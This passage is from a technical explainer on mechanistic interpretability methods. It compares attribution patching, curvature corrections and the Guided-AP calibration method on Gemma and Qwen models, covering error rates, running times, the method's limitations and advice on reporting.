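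Giving each gap a random sign and averaging the results can remove the interactions from a shared product. If both gaps keep their sign, u's share is −2 + 3 = 1. If v's gap changes sign, u's share is −2 − 3 = −5. The average is −2, which is u's own curvature. With many components, though, the result from one random choice of signs is very noisy. On indirect objects in Qwen3-8B, Zhang and colleagues found that the typical noise for a head was 5.8 times its own curvature with 32 heads, and 77 times with all 1,152. Reducing the noise for all 1,152 heads to the size of the curvature would take about 6,000 products for a single prompt, while patching them exactly takes 1,152 forward passes.

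### Learning the errors from exact patches

Guided-AP uses a few exact patches to correct the estimates for unpatched components. Luyang Zhang, Jialu Wang and one co-author introduced it in October 2026. Zhang and Wang also devised the curvature correction, so the evidence for both methods comes largely from the same people.

The method relies on three patterns in the errors. A few components account for most of the error, the errors on a single prompt often share a sign, and a component tends to have similar errors on different prompts for the same task. When Zhang and colleagues split their calibration prompts into two halves, the correlation between a head's errors in the two halves ranged from 0.57 to 0.81, depending on the task and model.

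For a single prompt, Guided-AP makes 256 exact patches per layer. It spreads 64 of them across the whole range of estimates and adds the median of their errors to every estimate it hasn't checked. It uses the other 192 on the components with the largest estimates. The median is less sensitive to outliers than the mean. If five sampled errors are −0.04, −0.03, −0.03, −0.02 and 0.50, the median is −0.03 but the mean is +0.08, which would shift most estimates the wrong way.

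On Gemma-2-9B, the average error was 17% to 26% lower than when Zhang and colleagues spent the same running time patching only the largest estimates. It was 11% to 24% lower on Qwen3-14B and 14% to 18% lower on Qwen3-32B. The next table compares methods on indirect objects in Gemma-2-9B, using 30 groups of prompts. Each error is summed over all neurons in a layer and shown as a share of the summed true effects. The curvature corrections and integrated gradients each cover the 256 neurons with the largest estimates.

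| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.47% | 0.3 |
| Exact patches on the largest estimates | 1.29% | 2.6 |
| One-step curvature correction | 1.32% | 18.7 |
| Five-step curvature correction | 1.31% | 169.2 |
| Integrated gradients, four points | 1.31% | 73.8 |
| Guided-AP | 0.95% | 2.7 |
| Exact patches on all neurons | 0% | 125.2 |

The five-step correction took longer on 256 neurons than exact patching did on all 14,336. This result is more convincing because it counts against an earlier method by two of the authors.

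Guided-AP's advantage depends on the task and the accuracy needed. Getting the error below 1% on indirect objects by patching the largest estimates took 2,416 patches and 7.9 times as long as Guided-AP. On subject-verb agreement, it took only 32 patches and about a third of Guided-AP's time. On facts, Guided-AP didn't get the error down to 1%.

The 64 sampled components must also be representative of the rest. When Zhang and colleagues instead took the median error from the components with the largest estimates, the correction made the results worse in eight of nine settings. Even with a representative sample, the correction doesn't solve the problem of false negatives, because a component with an effect of 2 and an estimate of zero still looks unimportant after a shift of −0.03.

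Guided-AP can also correct each head's average effect over many prompts. Zhang and colleagues made 1,600 exact patches on 50 calibration groups of prompts. They then added each head's mean error in those measurements to its average estimate on 100 new groups. The correction used no exact patches on the new prompts. For facts, it lowered the error of the averages by 75% to 79% in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Only 13% to 18% of heads had any calibration measurements, and the rest kept their original averages. Using the 1,600 exact effects directly as averages gave 6 to 15 times as much error across the tasks.

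The correction for a head helps only if it has the same sign as the head's average error and is less than twice as large. That condition often failed outside factual completion. On indirect objects in Qwen2.5-7B, the correction raised the error by 52%. Zhang and colleagues suspect selection bias, because they had measured each head on the prompts where its estimate was large. They found no clear improvement on subject-verb agreement in either model. Where the correction helped, they projected that the calibration would take about 500 to 2,700 prompts to save as much compute as it used, so on shorter analyses it is better to use that compute for exact patches.

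### What to report

"Attribution patching" can refer to estimates of either noising or denoising, so a report should state the replacement activations, the direction of the patch, the run used to compute the gradient, the exact components and positions, and the metric. If the report includes a correction, it should also state whether the calculation isolated each component or used a shared product.

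The report should also include the checks. One sentence can cover most of this: "We noised each head's output at all positions with a name swap, using the logit difference as the metric and the clean gradient; in 64 exact patches spread across the range of estimates, the median error was 0.02 and the largest was 0.4." If the researcher ran the random-subset test, the report should then give the bound, the confidence level and p.
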